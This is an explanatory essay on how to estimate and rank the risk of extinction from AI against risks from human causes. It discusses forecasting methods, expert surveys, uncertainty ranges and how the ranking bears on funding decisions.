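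### Deciding without a number

Hickman (2024), who works for Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique events can be useful, including for policy. Numerical forecasts let people track who is usually right about AI progress, and Hickman thinks governments can use them alongside scenarios and other tools.

A government that refuses to estimate the probability of extinction still acts as if it had an estimate. Suppose a restriction on AI would do as much harm as the loss of 10,000 lives, perhaps by delaying new medicines, and would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, the restriction would prevent more harm than it caused, on average, if the risk were above 1 in 80,000. A government that rejects the restriction acts as if the risk were lower than that, or as if the restriction would not work.

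The same calculation illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's worry. A guess of 1% is 800 times the threshold, so anyone who accepts it will accept the restriction, and much harsher ones, based on a number that nobody can defend. They add that people interpret these numbers differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

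They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader objected that someone who can't estimate the risk can hardly be confident about what would increase it, and that a good policy should also help if the risk turned out to be high. Both points seem right. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) takes the middle position that an expert's best guess may be the best evidence available, but that policymakers can ask for it in forms other than a probability.

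### Some methods are better than others

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. About 45% of the sources, including every one that discussed AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument.

They then informally rated each method on how well it uses the evidence (rigour), how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group could apply it, and how useful its results are.

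| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
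| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys that weight some people more | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

(A Bayesian network resembles a fault tree but can also represent one failure making another more likely.)

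No method does well on everything. Large scientific models come closest, and researchers have adapted them to pandemics, climate change and asteroids but not to AI. Estimates of some human risks are therefore better supported than estimates of AI risk, but the difference is smaller than the table suggests because the models' builders weren't trying to predict extinction.

Beard and colleagues recommended more structured methods for estimating AI risk, such as the Delphi technique. A panel of experts answers a question, reads an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answers again. Anyone whose answer is far from the rest has to explain why. The 2022 tournament used a similar process, but the two sides' estimates did not converge, so better procedures may improve the reasons people give without narrowing the range of their answers.

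Specialists in different fields may also need to be questioned differently. When David Manheim asked experts in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, many denied that it could happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why not, then had them describe what such a disease would have to be like, and they reached a fair degree of agreement. They still refused to let him quote them, because they thought that even discussing such an event could damage their reputations. AI researchers, by contrast, have signed public statements about extinction. If disease specialists are more reluctant to sound alarmist, comparing the two groups' estimates will make AI look worse than it should.

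Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied to the review in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted his point that more rigorous methods tend to be harder to use, but thought researchers could easily improve on both rigor and ease of use. Stating one's reasoning and degree of uncertainty takes very little effort. Beard, Rowe and Fox suspect that people avoid it because they fear looking unsure or being caught in a mistake.

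### Are the published figures too high?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in a series of essays that leading estimates of existential risk are much higher than the published arguments for them can support. He discusses climate change, engineered pandemics and AI, including Carlsmith's six-step estimate. The long history of predictions that the world will end is another reason for caution about any new one.

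One reply is that a poor argument for a 10% risk is not evidence for a 0.01% risk, which may also lack good grounds. Thorstad could answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the more surprising claim. But people disagree about which claim is more surprising, as the sceptics and the concerned participants did in 2023.

A ranking depends on whether authors exaggerate some risks more than others. If Ord's figures are all ten times too high, AI still comes first. AI would fall below nuclear war only if he had exaggerated its risk a hundred times as much as that of nuclear war, but it would fall below all the human causes combined if he had exaggerated its risk only about 15% more than theirs. Thorstad's criticism therefore seriously threatens the claim that AI poses a greater risk than all the human causes combined, but it is much weaker against the claim that AI poses a greater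 risk than nuclear war.

### What a ranking can mean

In an invented example, someone can say only that the risk from AI this century is between 0.1% and 20%, and the risk from humans between 0.05% and 5%. She spreads her probability evenly across each range on a logarithmic scale, so she thinks the AI risk is as likely to be between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. She also treats the two risks as independent.

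The average of a range from *a* to *b* on such a scale is (*b* − *a*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*):

AI: (20% − 0.1%) ÷ ln 200 ≈ 3.8%

humans: (5% − 0.05%) ÷ ln 100 ≈ 1.1%

The average risk from AI is about three and a half times the average risk from humans. But if one value is picked at random from each range, the human risk is higher in about 31% of cases. The AI risk is more than ten times the human risk in 28% of cases, and the human risk is more than ten times the AI risk in 5%. So "AI is the greater risk" reasonably summarizes her beliefs, but she should expect that ranking to be wrong almost a third of the time.

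The next table changes one end of one range at a time.

| Version | Average AI risk | Average human risk | Human risk is higher in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranges | 3.8% | 1.1% | 31% of cases |
| AI risk could be as low as 0.001% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 63% |
| AI risk can't be above 5% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 42% |
| Human risk could be as high as 20% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 44% |

In the second version, humans are probably the greater risk, but AI has the higher average because a small chance of a very large AI risk raises it a great deal. Even with the original ranges, three-quarters of AI's average comes from the quarter of cases in which the risk is above 5%. For this kind of reason, Bates calls averages misleading in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from AI that escapes control is about 1.6%, but he prefers to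 say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

The invented ranges are narrow compared with the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI. The middle 90% of the nonzero forecasts ran from about one in a million to 37%, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*.

How often the order reverses also depends on whether the two risks are independent. Someone who learns that governments handle crises badly, for example, should raise both estimates. If the two risks always sat at the same point in their ranges, AI would be two to four times as dangerous in every case, and the order would never reverse. If a high AI risk always went with a low human risk, the order would reverse in about 40% of cases. That might be roughly right if the most capable AI were both the hardest to control and the best at preventing wars and epidemics. Under each of these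 assumptions, the average risk is 3.8% for AI and 1.1% for humans. We can therefore be very confident about the order even when each risk has a wide range, provided that the same unknowns raise or lower both.

### A comparison that others can check

Readers can check a ranking only if they know what question it answers. For example, both estimates could cover the death of all humans by 2126. It also helps to state what precautions the estimates assume. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that this is especially awkward for AI. For climate change, one can imagine a world that makes no effort to cut emissions, but companies try to make AI do what people want as an ordinary part of building a product, so there is no obvious world "without safety work" to use as a baseline. Beard and colleagues assume that people will keep reducing each risk about as much as they do now, which seems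 the simplest choice.

Researchers should decide how to classify mixed cases before collecting estimates, unless they report those cases separately. In the invented example, if more than about 1.3 percentage points of AI's 3.8% came from people misusing AI, counting that share as human risk instead would make the human average higher than AI's.

The same people should estimate both risks by the same method. If they split AI extinction into six steps, they should also split nuclear extinction into steps, and look equally hard for routes that skip some of them. Each person should give a range for each risk and say whether the two would rise and fall together. It would also help to follow the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses one set of words for how likely something is and another for how confident its authors are. An asteroid strike could then be rated "extremely unlikely,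 high confidence", and extinction from AI "unlikely, low confidence".

The last step is to test what would reverse the ranking. The estimator varies the outcome, the end date, the rule for mixed cases, the group of people, the way of averaging and the ends of the ranges, first one at a time and then in plausible pairs, and publishes every change that puts the other risk first. The tournament's superforecasters would fail this test because their ranking of AI and nuclear weapons changes with the outcome. Their ranking still has some value, but anyone who quotes it has to say which outcome it is for.

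### Does the order matter for action?

The tournament's organisers also asked participants how they would divide money and researchers' time between efforts to prevent catastrophes. Hadshar reports the answers to three questions, which were asked both before and after the tournament: how to divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on prevention. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share, except that in the final survey the superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk than to AI.

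The superforecasters chose to put extra money toward reducing AI risk even though they rated that risk low. According to Hadshar, this was because they thought the work was underfunded at the time. If neither risk had been funded yet, they would have spent more on nuclear risk, but others were already funding that, so an extra dollar would do more good on AI. They gave these answers in 2022, and neglect is a weaker reason to fund work on AI risk if it has since attracted more money and attention.

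How much a given effort would reduce each risk also matters. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) works out the best way to divide a budget among independent extinction risks. Humanity has to survive all of them, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. If it has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because 9% × 40% (3.6%) is more than 4% × 80% (3.2%). In one of the paper's experiments, 783 people divided an imaginary $100 million among three such risks. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the dangers humanity was least likely to survive.

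This effect is large only when survival is unlikely. With average risks of 3.8% from AI and 1.1% from humans, removing one percentage point of AI risk is worth only about 3% more than removing one point of human risk. The choice between programmes therefore depends mainly on how many points each would remove for the same money. If one would cut AI risk by a tenth, removing 0.38 points, and another would halve human risk, removing 0.55, the money should go to the second, even though human risk is smaller.

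A doctoral researcher writing in Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests first deciding how high the risk would have to be to change a particular decision, then asking whether it is above that level. Many decisions don't need a ranking. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA would make it harder for either a terrorist or an AI system to obtain a pathogen, and better protection for nuclear weapons would help against both human error and a hostile AI. The ranking matters more when reducing one risk increases the other, as would happen if delaying AI left people longer without its help against war and disease.
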